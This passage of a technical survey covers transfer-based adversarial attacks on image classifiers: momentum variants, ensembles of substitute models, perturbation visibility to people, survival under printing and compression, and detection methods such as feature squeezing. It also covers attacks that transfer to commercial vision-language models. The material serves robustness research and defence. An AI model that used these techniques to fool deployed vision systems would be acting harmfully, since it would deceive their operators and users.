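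where p is the share of pixel values at which the two gradients have the same sign, with each value weighted by |hᵢ|. If p = 1, the step is as good as white-box FGSM. If p = 0.5, it does nothing. With p = 0.55, it still achieves a tenth of the white-box gain. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if they all have equal weight, random noise typically achieves 1/√150,528 of the white-box gain, or about 0.26%. The transferred step is nearly 40 times as effective.

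Further steps on the substitute don't necessarily improve this agreement. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is the sum of a part that both models share, +0.2, and a part specific to the substitute, −0.5. The total is −0.3, so the attack lowers the pixel, which raises the substitute's loss but tends to lower the target's. FGSM has the same problem, but BIM can make it worse because it computes each new gradient at an image already tailored to the substitute. Dong and colleagues say that BIM "overfits" the substitute, by analogy with a model that memorises its training data, while FGSM "underfits" it because the linear estimate fails over a large step.

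### The experiments behind MI-FGSM

In 2017, Dong and colleagues tested whether momentum could avoid both problems, using 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Four networks had ordinary training, and the other three had ensemble adversarial training, which also uses adversarial examples built on other, fixed models. The perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, and BIM and MI-FGSM took ten steps. The table shows success rates for examples built on Inception v3.

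| Target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, defended | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, defended | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the other ordinary networks as the substitute. MI-FGSM transferred best in all twelve pairings of a substitute with a different ordinary network, and FGSM beat BIM in ten. Testing only on the substitute would not have shown the benefit of momentum, because BIM and MI-FGSM both succeed there on essentially every image.

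Further experiments varied the attack settings, with Inception v3 as the substitute. Transfer was best with a decay factor μ of about 1. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, BIM's success on the other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. As the budget ε rose from 1 to 40, success on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion for all three attacks, but fastest for MI-FGSM, which could therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller budget. On Inception v3 itself, the iterative attacks soon reached 100%, while FGSM became less successful at large budgets.

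Dong and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for BIM. They take this as a sign that momentum stabilises the attack's direction. However, some of that similarity follows from how momentum is computed. With μ = 1, the running sum at step ten contains the nine gradients that determined step nine, so the two steps would resemble each other even if momentum had no effect on transfer.

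### Overfitting or larger perturbations?

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that a stable direction carries the attack past local maxima that exist only in the substitute. As an alternative, they suggest that a stable direction makes the perturbation larger in ℓ2 and that larger perturbations transfer better.

Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget ε can differ greatly in overall size. With ε = 16 and ten steps of ε/10, or 1.6, a pixel that moves the same way at every step changes by 16, while one that moves up five times and down five times returns to its original value. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) measured this difference as the root mean square change per pixel value, which was about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum. FGSM pushes every pixel to the limit, so its root mean square change is close to 16.

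Chen and colleagues tested how perturbation size affects transfer, using seven optimisation methods, four substitutes and nine targets. When they stopped every method at the same loss on the substitute, transfer closely followed the size of the perturbation. Under this rule, momentum did not produce larger perturbations than plain gradient descent and did not transfer better. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded larger perturbations improved transfer in every case.

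Finally, they fixed the root mean square change at 15, and almost all of the methods then transferred equally well. But 15 is close to the per-pixel maximum of 16, so almost every pixel must be near its limit, and the methods can differ in little except which way each pixel moves. The result therefore doesn't show how the methods would compare at PGD's usual size of 7.

Perturbation size also can't explain why momentum beats FGSM, whose perturbations are larger. In Dong and colleagues' ℓ2 experiments, the iterative attacks took ten steps of length ε/10, which together can't move an image further than the one-step attack's single step of length ε, leaving aside the limits on valid pixel values. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the iterative attack on 39.9%, and the iterative attack with momentum on 67.6%.

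*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives further evidence that direction matters. It measures interaction, which is how strongly the effect of changing one part of an image depends on changes to other parts. Among perturbations of equal ℓ2 length, those with more interaction transferred less well. The paper also proves, for simplified attacks that don't take signs, that many steps produce more interaction on average than one, and that momentum reduces it. For the momentum proof, Wang, Ren and colleagues modified the attack, because they considered it unfair to compare the original with BIM when the perturbations differ in size. These results fit the overfitting account, since a perturbation whose parts work only in combination is more likely to depend on details of the substitute.

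Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Larger perturbations probably account for much of momentum's advantage over BIM, but its advantage over FGSM must come from their direction. Reporting only ε does not separate the two effects.

### Attacking several substitutes at once

If an attack overfits one substitute, using several should help. In the earlier example, one pixel's gradient had a shared part of +0.2 and a peculiar part of −0.5. Suppose two more substitutes have the same shared part and peculiar parts of +0.3 and +0.1. The three peculiar parts average about −0.03, so the average gradient is about +0.17, and the attack now moves the pixel in the direction that works on all models.

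Dong and colleagues attacked three ordinary networks together by averaging their logits, then tested the images on the fourth.

| Held-out target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

BIM now transfers better than FGSM to every target, although it usually did worse with a single substitute. This is good evidence for the overfitting explanation, because FGSM still makes the largest perturbations. With three substitutes, BIM's extra steps exploit more of the weaknesses that the networks share. The number of queries per image also triples, from 20 to 60.

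Averaging the networks' probabilities or losses worked less well than averaging their logits. MI-FGSM fooled the held-out Inception v3 on 83.3% of images with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Defended networks were harder to fool. With six substitutes and 20 steps, MI-FGSM succeeded on 23.3% to 40.3% of images, depending on which defended network was held out.

Targeted attacks transferred poorly even with an ensemble, since the target model had to predict the specific wrong class the attacker chose. At ε = 48, three times the usual budget, MI-FGSM with six substitutes succeeded 17.6% of the time on the held-out Inception v3 and under 1% on defended networks.

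The momentum method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). Entrants had to fool defences they hadn't seen, with perturbation budgets between 4 and 16. But Sharma, Le and Alzantot report in *CAAD 2018* (2018) that the winning team saw no transfer in the targeted track and instead focused on fooling the models defenders were likely to use. Its win there was therefore closer to a white-box success.

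Sharma and colleagues entered a successor competition in 2018 with a perturbation budget of 32. They first tried the untargeted method that had won the earlier competition, using eight substitutes and seven steps. It fooled NASNet, an ordinarily trained network outside the ensemble, on 92.9% of images, compared with 33.9% for FGSM from Inception v3 alone, but came only seventh in the development round. They replaced it with a neural network trained in advance to produce perturbations, which fooled NASNet on every image and won the untargeted track. The training didn't count toward the competition's time limit, so the network's advantage doesn't show that it was more efficient overall.

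### Later momentum variants

The Nesterov variant, NI-FGSM, changes where the attack computes its gradient. MI-FGSM computes it at the current image, x_t. NI-FGSM first looks ahead in the direction of the accumulated sum and computes it at

$$x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$$

If the loss starts to fall in that direction, the attack can detect the drop before taking the step, which should reduce the delay that momentum causes when the gradient reverses.

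The scale of g_t affects the look-ahead. If each gradient is divided by its ℓ1 norm, the absolute values in the sum add up to at most ten after ten steps, spread over 150,528 values. With α = 1.6, the look-ahead would shift each pixel value by at most about 0.0001 of a brightness level on average, which is far too little to be useful. Dividing by the average absolute value instead makes the look-ahead about as long as a real step or longer. The choice does not change the MI-FGSM attack, which uses only the signs of g_t.

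Variance tuning, which *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) introduced, changes the gradient that enters the sum. The attack samples gradients at random points around the current image and computes

$$V(x_t) = \text{average gradient nearby} - \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)$$

Variance tuning then adds V to the current gradient before normalising and accumulating. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a form in which the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the average nearby gradient. In this form, VMI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with momentum, is MI-FGSM with averaged gradients.

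Averaging gradients over nearby points helps an attack transfer because it moves the input towards broad peaks in the substitute's loss. The target's loss surface is similar but not identical, so a narrow peak on the substitute may be missing or slightly displaced on the target. A broad peak is more likely to overlap a region where the target's loss is also high.

The idea predates variance tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that attacks that averaged gradients over noisy copies of an image transferred better than momentum attacks, and that combining the two methods worked better than momentum alone.

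### Comparing the variants under equal settings

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred transfer attacks, often comparing them with weak alternatives. In a 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran many of these attacks on the same 1,000 images, using a ResNet-50 substitute and a budget of 16/255. The iterative attacks below ran for ten steps. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

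| Attack | Queries per image | ResNet-50 itself | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 20 | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 20 | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 20 | 100.0% | 38.9% | 15.4% | 29.7% | 35.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | about 400 | 99.6% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 48.8% |

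The last column excludes ResNet-50, the substitute model. The benchmark's published averages include it, which inflates the scores of attacks that overfit to it. BIM trails FGSM by only 2.6 points in those averages, but by 7 points on the twelve models attacked by transfer.

Even these averages overstate how well the attacks work on defended models. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, even when the target may have misclassified the image before the attack. One adversarially trained target had an error rate of 39.7% under BIM and 41.9% under VMI-FGSM, with the other three attacks in between. Because the error rate varied so little across such different attacks, the attacks probably did not cause most of the errors.

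NI-FGSM's small advantage over MI-FGSM may depend on the rest of the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) reported much larger differences with an Inception v3 substitute. On three other ordinary networks, MI-FGSM succeeded on 36% to 45% of images and NI-FGSM on 41% to 52%. The paper's own variant, which looks ahead along the previous gradient, succeeded on 49% to 60%.

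Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, compared the same three variants with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, using ten networks as both substitutes and targets. They also transformed the image randomly at each step by resizing and shifting it, adding noise and dropping patches of the perturbation. The best version of each momentum variant left the targets with an average accuracy of 42.42% to 42.46%, so the choice of momentum rule hardly mattered with strong image transformations. PGD usually transferred slightly worse than BIM, so its random start brought no benefit here.

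VMI-FGSM has a much larger advantage but needs far more computation. Li and colleagues note that variance tuning normally computes 20 gradients per step, which raises the number of queries over ten steps from 20 to about 400. When they gave a simple baseline the same number of gradients and the same random noise, it transferred better than variance tuning. They conclude that the benefit probably comes from gradient averaging and not from the claimed mechanism, as the cancellation in the formula would suggest.

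The best number of steps is also uncertain. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that most transfer attacks improved up to about 50 steps and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM did best at ten steps and got worse with more. They attribute this to an excessive build-up of past gradients, and found that gradually reducing the step size restored the performance of MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM at 50 steps.

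*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports the opposite for VMI-FGSM, which kept improving with more steps. The step-size rule may explain the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues kept the step size constant, so more steps also let the attack move farther, whereas a step of ε/K shrinks as the number of steps K grows. According to *Bag of Tricks*, later researchers took ten steps as their default after the original MI-FGSM experiments used ten.

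### Vision transformers and commercial models

Momentum attacks worked well on the networks of 2017 but only weakly on vision transformers. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM fooled ViT on 14.5% of images and Swin on 28.1%. Tao, Long and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with a ResNet-34 substitute. On four transformer-type networks, MI-FGSM succeeded on 12% to 26% of images, NI-FGSM on 13% to 27% and VMI-FGSM on 18% to 36%.

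Attacking more substitutes helps here too. Using MI-FGSM on four convolutional networks together, Wang, Ge and colleagues reached 32.2% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin, more than twice the single-substitute rates. On ViT, this ensemble did about as well as VMI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone and used roughly a fifth as many queries, though query time varies between networks.

The type of network is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of twelve models from four families. Adversarial examples transferred fairly well within a family, but transfer was also high across families between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. The similarity of two models' adversarial perturbations predicted transfer better than the similarity of their architectures, but measuring perturbation similarity requires access to both models.

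The best substitute can also depend on the attack. Among the ten networks Li and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 was the best substitute for plain BIM, while ViT was the best for BIM with random transformations and momentum. Inception v3, the substitute in most of Dong and colleagues' detailed tests, was the worst of the ten for this stronger attack. Some of the low transfer rates from 2017 may therefore be due to the choice of substitute.

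Newer attacks transfer far better than MI-FGSM. OPS, the strongest in the 2026 benchmark, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. With the same ResNet-50 substitute and the same budget of 16/255, it fooled ViT on 90.6% of images and Swin on 96.3%. Targeted attacks have also improved. With 300 steps, an attack that learns which image transformations to use made Swin choose the intended class for 84.3% of images and made ViT do so for 41.5%. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that many such gains require much more computation and recommend that researchers report how much they use.

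Commercial vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, are harder targets because their makers don't publish the weights, and an attacker may have to use a substitute trained on different data for a different task. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) shows pictures of cats, altered using the public model Florence-2, that GPT-4V described as dogs. These examples show that such transfer is possible, but we can't tell from selected successes how often it happens.

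*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests transfer more systematically, on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. Direct transfer from one substitute was less effective on these models than on open ones, so the researchers combined several substitutes with random resizing and padding. In this stronger setting, their attack outperformed earlier ones on all three models. The techniques that helped against image classifiers therefore still help, though success is harder to define for a model that writes sentences than for one that chooses a class.

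### Why failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness

A successful transfer attack is as conclusive as a successful white-box attack, because the misclassified image lies within the budget whichever model supplied the gradients. But a failed transfer attack may only mean that the substitute was unsuitable. Mądry and colleagues' results for their defended CIFAR-10 network show how misleading such a failure can be. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and the table gives its accuracy under attack at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

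| Source of the gradients | FGSM | PGD, seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| The defended network itself | 56.1% | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy with the same defence | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| An ordinarily trained network of the same architecture | 85.6% | 86.0% |

PGD lowered the defended network's accuracy by 1.3 points when it used the ordinary network's gradients, so a tester with only the ordinary network might have thought the defended one almost perfectly robust. With the defended network's own gradients, PGD lowered accuracy by 37.3 points in the same number of steps. Matching the defended network's training strengthened the transfer attack much more than matching its architecture, which helped little.

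A transfer attack can fail because of the attack method as well as the substitute. In the 2026 benchmark, ViT still classified 85.5% of the images correctly under MI-FGSM, but only 9.4% of the same images under OPS. At least 89% of the images on which MI-FGSM failed therefore weren't robust at that budget, and OPS showed this without access to ViT's gradients.

Transfer tests are most useful to a defender as a check on white-box tests. If transferred examples cause more errors than white-box examples do, the white-box test is faulty. Normally they should cause fewer, in which case the tester has learned only how one substitute and one attack perform, and a real attacker may choose better ones.

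## Experiments on perturbation size: people, cameras and automatic detectors

A larger perturbation budget generally makes an attack more likely to succeed, whether it uses the target's own gradients or a substitute model's. Attackers may still prefer a small budget if they need the change to escape notice by people or automatic detectors. Ordinary processing, such as photography or compression, can also remove the attack's effect before anyone looks for it. These outcomes don't always go together, since a detector may flag a perturbation that no one can see, and obvious noise may survive printing.

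### The same budget, different amounts of change

FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget ε, whereas BIM and PGD can change some values by less. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) measured the resulting perturbations on 100 images from each of three datasets. The last column below gives each perturbation's ℓ2 length divided by the length it would have if every value changed by ε.

| Dataset | Attack | ε (0–1 scale) | Success rate | ℓ2 length | Share of maximum length |
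|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.302 | 46% | 5.905 | 70% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.302 | 91% | 4.758 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.016 | 85% | 0.863 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 0.008 | 92% | 0.368 | 85% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.008 | 99% | 3.009 | 99% |
| ImageNet | BIM | 0.004 | 100% | 1.406 | 92% |

FGSM and BIM had the same budget only in the MNIST rows. There, BIM's perturbations were 19% shorter than FGSM's and succeeded twice as often. FGSM's perturbations are well below the maximum length on MNIST because much of each image is pure black, and a black pixel can't get any darker. On the other two datasets, FGSM had twice BIM's budget, so only the shares are comparable.

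The gap was much wider in the transfer experiments of Chen and colleagues, where PGD's root mean square change was less than half what FGSM's would be with the same ε. The difference matters for nearly every result below.

### When people notice a change

Researchers usually justify a small ε by saying that people won't see the change. This assumes that a pixel norm tracks human perception, but it doesn't always. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating a picture slightly produces a large norm, although people barely notice the rotation. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while keeping the norm small.

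Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, showed people perturbed MNIST and CIFAR-10 thumbnails. They found that two perturbed versions of an image could be equally far from the original in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, yet people might assign them to different classes. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, objected that people notice a change in a normal-sized picture long before they would name its subject differently.

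Sen and colleagues therefore measured the smallest change that people could notice. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat at 299 × 299 pixels and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until the picture first looked different from the original. They could go back to check. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Eight of the ten perturbations were artificial patterns, which changed every affected value by the same amount. The table gives the median change, on the 0–255 scale, at which people noticed some of these patterns.

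| Picture | Values changed | Just noticeable change |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red channel of 288 random pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red channel of 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red channel of 288 random pixels | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three channels of 96 random pixels | 31 |
| Panda | All channels of a central 101 × 101 square | 6 |
| Panda | All channels of the whole picture | 9.5 |

The perturbations in the first four rows each change exactly 288 values. If people judged by any pixel norm, they would notice both cat patterns at the same strength, and likewise both panda patterns. Instead, they were much more sensitive to changes around the eyes and to changes in all three colours at once. In the last two rows, people needed a stronger change to notice a perturbation of the whole picture than one of the square alone, even though changing the whole picture includes changing the square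 and is therefore the larger perturbation by every norm except ℓ∞. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white panda.

The other two perturbations came from FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception v3, scaled up or down. Dividing the published norms by the number of values gives a rough estimate of how large the perturbations were when people noticed them. For FGSM on the panda, the median was about 4 brightness levels per value, which corresponds to an ε of about 4. For PGD on the macaw, the median was a root mean square change of about 2. People noticed a fade of the whole macaw picture towards mid-grey only at about 8.5 on the same measure, so they were about four times as sensitive to the PGD noise as to this smooth change.

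RobustBench's ImageNet budget is also 4, so people who carefully compare the original and altered images can probably see some perturbations that researchers treat as invisible. But these participants were looking for a difference and could look back at the original. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably miss changes of this size. Kurakin and colleagues limited ε to 16 in their photographic experiments because they judged that people would see such perturbations as slight noise, if at all.

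### Looking for a better measure of visibility

Sen and colleagues also tried structural similarity (a standard measure of image quality), the earth mover's distance between pixel values, and the distance between the images' representations inside Inception v3. None of them matched people's judgements. The Inception distance did especially badly on attacks. When people could only just see the change to the macaw, its median was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for random red dots. This makes sense because the PGD perturbation was designed to disrupt that same network. The 3-norm, which cubes each change before adding them up, came closest to people's judgements, but its values at the just noticeable point still varied a good deal.

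In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of how faithful adversarial images looked to the originals. Similarly, they found that the usual ℓp norms did not correlate with the ratings. They published the ratings so that others could test replacements for the norms.

Some researchers have limited attacks with LPIPS, a measure trained on human judgements, in place of ε. LPIPS uses a neural network to compare images, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too small for people to see often reverse such a metric's ranking of which of two images is more like a third. Replacing ε with a learned metric could therefore give the attacker another network to fool.

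For the four attacks compared here, ε is a usable guide to visibility because they all add similar-looking noise, which is easier to see as it increases. It is a poor guide across different types of attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an attacked image, where 0.5 is the ideal score for an attack with no visible trace. BIM's score fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when its average ℓ∞ perturbation rose to about 0.35 on the 0–1 scale. Scores for attacks that altered colours or textures fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 at large norms.

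### When perturbations influence people

People might also see a perturbation, dismiss it as noise and still be influenced by it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of human peripheral vision, then attacked all ten at once with an iterative targeted method at ε = 32. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a burst of random patterns. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

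Any noise might make briefly shown pictures harder to recognise, so the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same image. This kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the predictions of two networks outside the ensemble on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

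Most participants did worse with the normal perturbations than with the flipped ones: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In a further test at ε = 40, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "dog" and "cat" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". In all three groups, they picked the attacker's class significantly more than half the time, which would not happen if the noise merely made pictures harder to see.

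Without a time limit, people generally weren't fooled. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) did find a small difference in a version of the cat-and-dog test with unlimited viewing, where the error rate was 13.5% with a normal perturbation and 8.9% with a flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that at ε = 32 the perturbation may simply cover up details that people need. They also report the brief-viewing experiment, with the same number of participants in each group as Elsayed and colleagues, so the data are probably the same and shouldn't count as a replication.

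Their main experiments used much smaller perturbations, from ε = 2 to ε = 16. Participants looked at two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

| Comparison | Participants | Average bias towards the predicted choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture made more like its own class, or less like it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
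| Picture perturbed towards another class, or with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Picture perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The bias is how far the share of predicted choices exceeded the 50% expected by chance, averaged over the four budgets. The excess grew with ε but was already statistically reliable at ε = 2. In the last comparison, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials at that budget, while a network whose gradients weren't used in the attack did so on 85.3%.

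The last comparison is the most convincing because the researchers alternated between two questions about the same pairs of pictures. When asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, people tended to choose one picture, but their choices shifted towards the second when the question named the other class. A preference for the sharper or less noisy picture couldn't explain this shift. People also made few errors when classifying a single perturbed image, even at ε = 16, so the pictures hadn't really changed class.

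Some earlier claims about people and adversarial images have weaker support. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to a wide range of images, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found the agreement weak and attributed much of it to educated guesses, which people could make from superficial features such as colour because they had few answers to choose from. With better controls, agreement dropped to near chance. Many of those images were synthetic patterns, so this criticism doesn't directly refute the results for slightly perturbed photographs. It is still a good reason to treat a 52% choice rate as a slight bias in a forced choice, far smaller than the widespread errors that networks make at the same ε.

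### Printing and photographing adversarial images

An attacker who can't feed a file directly to a model may have to put an image in front of its camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in 2016 with attacks on Inception v3. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, deliberately leaving the angle, distance and lighting loosely controlled. They used codes in the corners of each page to crop the photos automatically.

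For each attack and budget, they selected 102 images at random. They then took the images that the model had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and calculated the destruction rate, which is the share of these that the model classified correctly again once they had been photographed.

| ε (0–255 scale) | FGSM | BIM | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
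| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

After being photographed, most of the FGSM examples at ε = 2 were classified correctly again, but only 12.5% of those at ε = 16 were. Only about 50 of the 102 images counted towards the ε = 16 figure, so 12.5% is around six images, and differences of a few percentage points between conditions mean little.

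At ε = 16, the camera reversed the ranking of the attacks.

| Model accuracy at ε = 16 | FGSM | BIM | Iterative least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files of the attacked images | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Photographs of the attacked images | 36.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Photographs of the clean images | 79.8% | 72.9% | 71.1% |

The least-likely-class attack fooled the model on nearly every file but was the weakest of the three on paper. FGSM lost almost nothing.

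Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns in exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. Their explanation is supported by a further test, which used only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it. At ε = 16, selecting images this way lowered the destruction rate for FGSM to 5.1%, but raised it to 60.0% for BIM and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. The model's confidence in its wrong answer on the digital image was therefore a poor predictor of whether an iterative attack would survive the process.

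Perturbation size could explain part of the difference between FGSM and BIM. If BIM's root mean square change at ε = 16 was about 7, as Chen and colleagues measured for PGD, then it is fairer to compare it with FGSM at ε = 8. The destruction rates are then 40.4% for BIM and 33.3% for FGSM, a gap well within sampling error. Size alone is a less plausible explanation for the least-likely-class attack, because its rate was 72.2% with the same budget, step size and number of steps as BIM.

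None of these attacks accounted for printing or photography, so an attacker who did could do better than these results show. Kurakin and colleagues also tested some of their printouts on a phone app for image recognition that ran a different model, and the app misclassified them too.

### Blur, noise and compression

Photography combines several kinds of distortion, so Kurakin and colleagues tested simpler ones separately on 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from iterative attacks. FGSM examples were again the hardest to undo, and no transformation undid every adversarial example.

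*Feature Squeezing* applied similar processing as a possible defence, including median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The table shows accuracy before and after smoothing with a 2 × 2 window, using the budgets given at the start of this section. CW∞ is an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, here aimed at the least likely class.

| Images | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | ImageNet before | ImageNet after |
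|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15% | 38% | 1% | 22% |
| BIM | 8% | 56% | 0% | 28% |
| CW∞ | 0% | 86% | 0% | 81% |
| Clean test images | 94.8% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 65.4% |

Smoothing nearly defeated the Carlini–Wagner attack, the most successful of the three, and was least effective against FGSM, which made the largest perturbations. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 6 points.

The effect of rounding pixel values depends heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, rounding every pixel to pure black or pure white raised accuracy from 54% to 92% under FGSM and from 9% to 87% under BIM, and lowered accuracy on clean digits by only 0.1 percentage points. Moving a black MNIST pixel from 0 to 0.3 leaves it below the cut-off of 0.5, so rounding turns it black again. Photographs have many intermediate shades, and rounding them this coarsely destroys the picture.

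### Detecting an attack by its fragility

If processing often undoes an attack but rarely affects a clean image, a defender can use the difference as an alarm. The feature-squeezing detector runs the model on the original image and on a processed ("squeezed") copy, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \big|\,p_i(x) - p_i(x_{\text{squeezed}})\,\big|$$

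The score ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for an image, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 for its squeezed copy. The score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6, which is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector would flag the image. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of such methods, describes a simpler rule that flags an image whenever squeezing changes the predicted class.

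*Feature Squeezing* combined several kinds of processing, took the highest score, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images in a training set exceeded it. The following rates come from separate images and count only attacks that fooled the model.

| Dataset | ε for FGSM | ε for BIM | FGSM detected | BIM detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.302 | 0.302 | 100% | 97.9% | 4.0% |
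| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 20.8% | 55.0% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 0.004 | 43.4% | 64.4% | 8.3% |

Each detection rate is based on roughly 50 images or fewer, but the pattern on the colour datasets is clear. The detector caught at least 91% of the Carlini–Wagner examples but, surprisingly, missed most of those from FGSM, the oldest and crudest attack. *Feature Squeezing* suggests that FGSM's perturbations are too large for the processing to remove. If the squeezed copy still fools the model in the same way, the two predictions agree and the score stays low.

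A false-alarm rate of 5% also means that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in every thousand images submitted to the CIFAR-10 model is a BIM attack. Out of 100,000 images, the detector would catch 55 of the 100 attacks and raise about 4,900 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms to 1.28% lowered the detector's overall detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 84.5% to 61.9%.

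### Training a network to recognise attacks

A defender can instead train a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They generated an adversarial version of every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the detector on the original and adversarial images. Their attacks included FGSM and ten-step BIM with budgets from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 scale. They say people can't see any difference at these budgets.

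They measured the detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier below 30% accuracy, and 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. They don't give false-alarm rates separately. With this mix, 90% accuracy means that the false-alarm and miss rates add to 20%, so a detector could reach 90% by catching every attack and wrongly flagging a fifth of the clean images.

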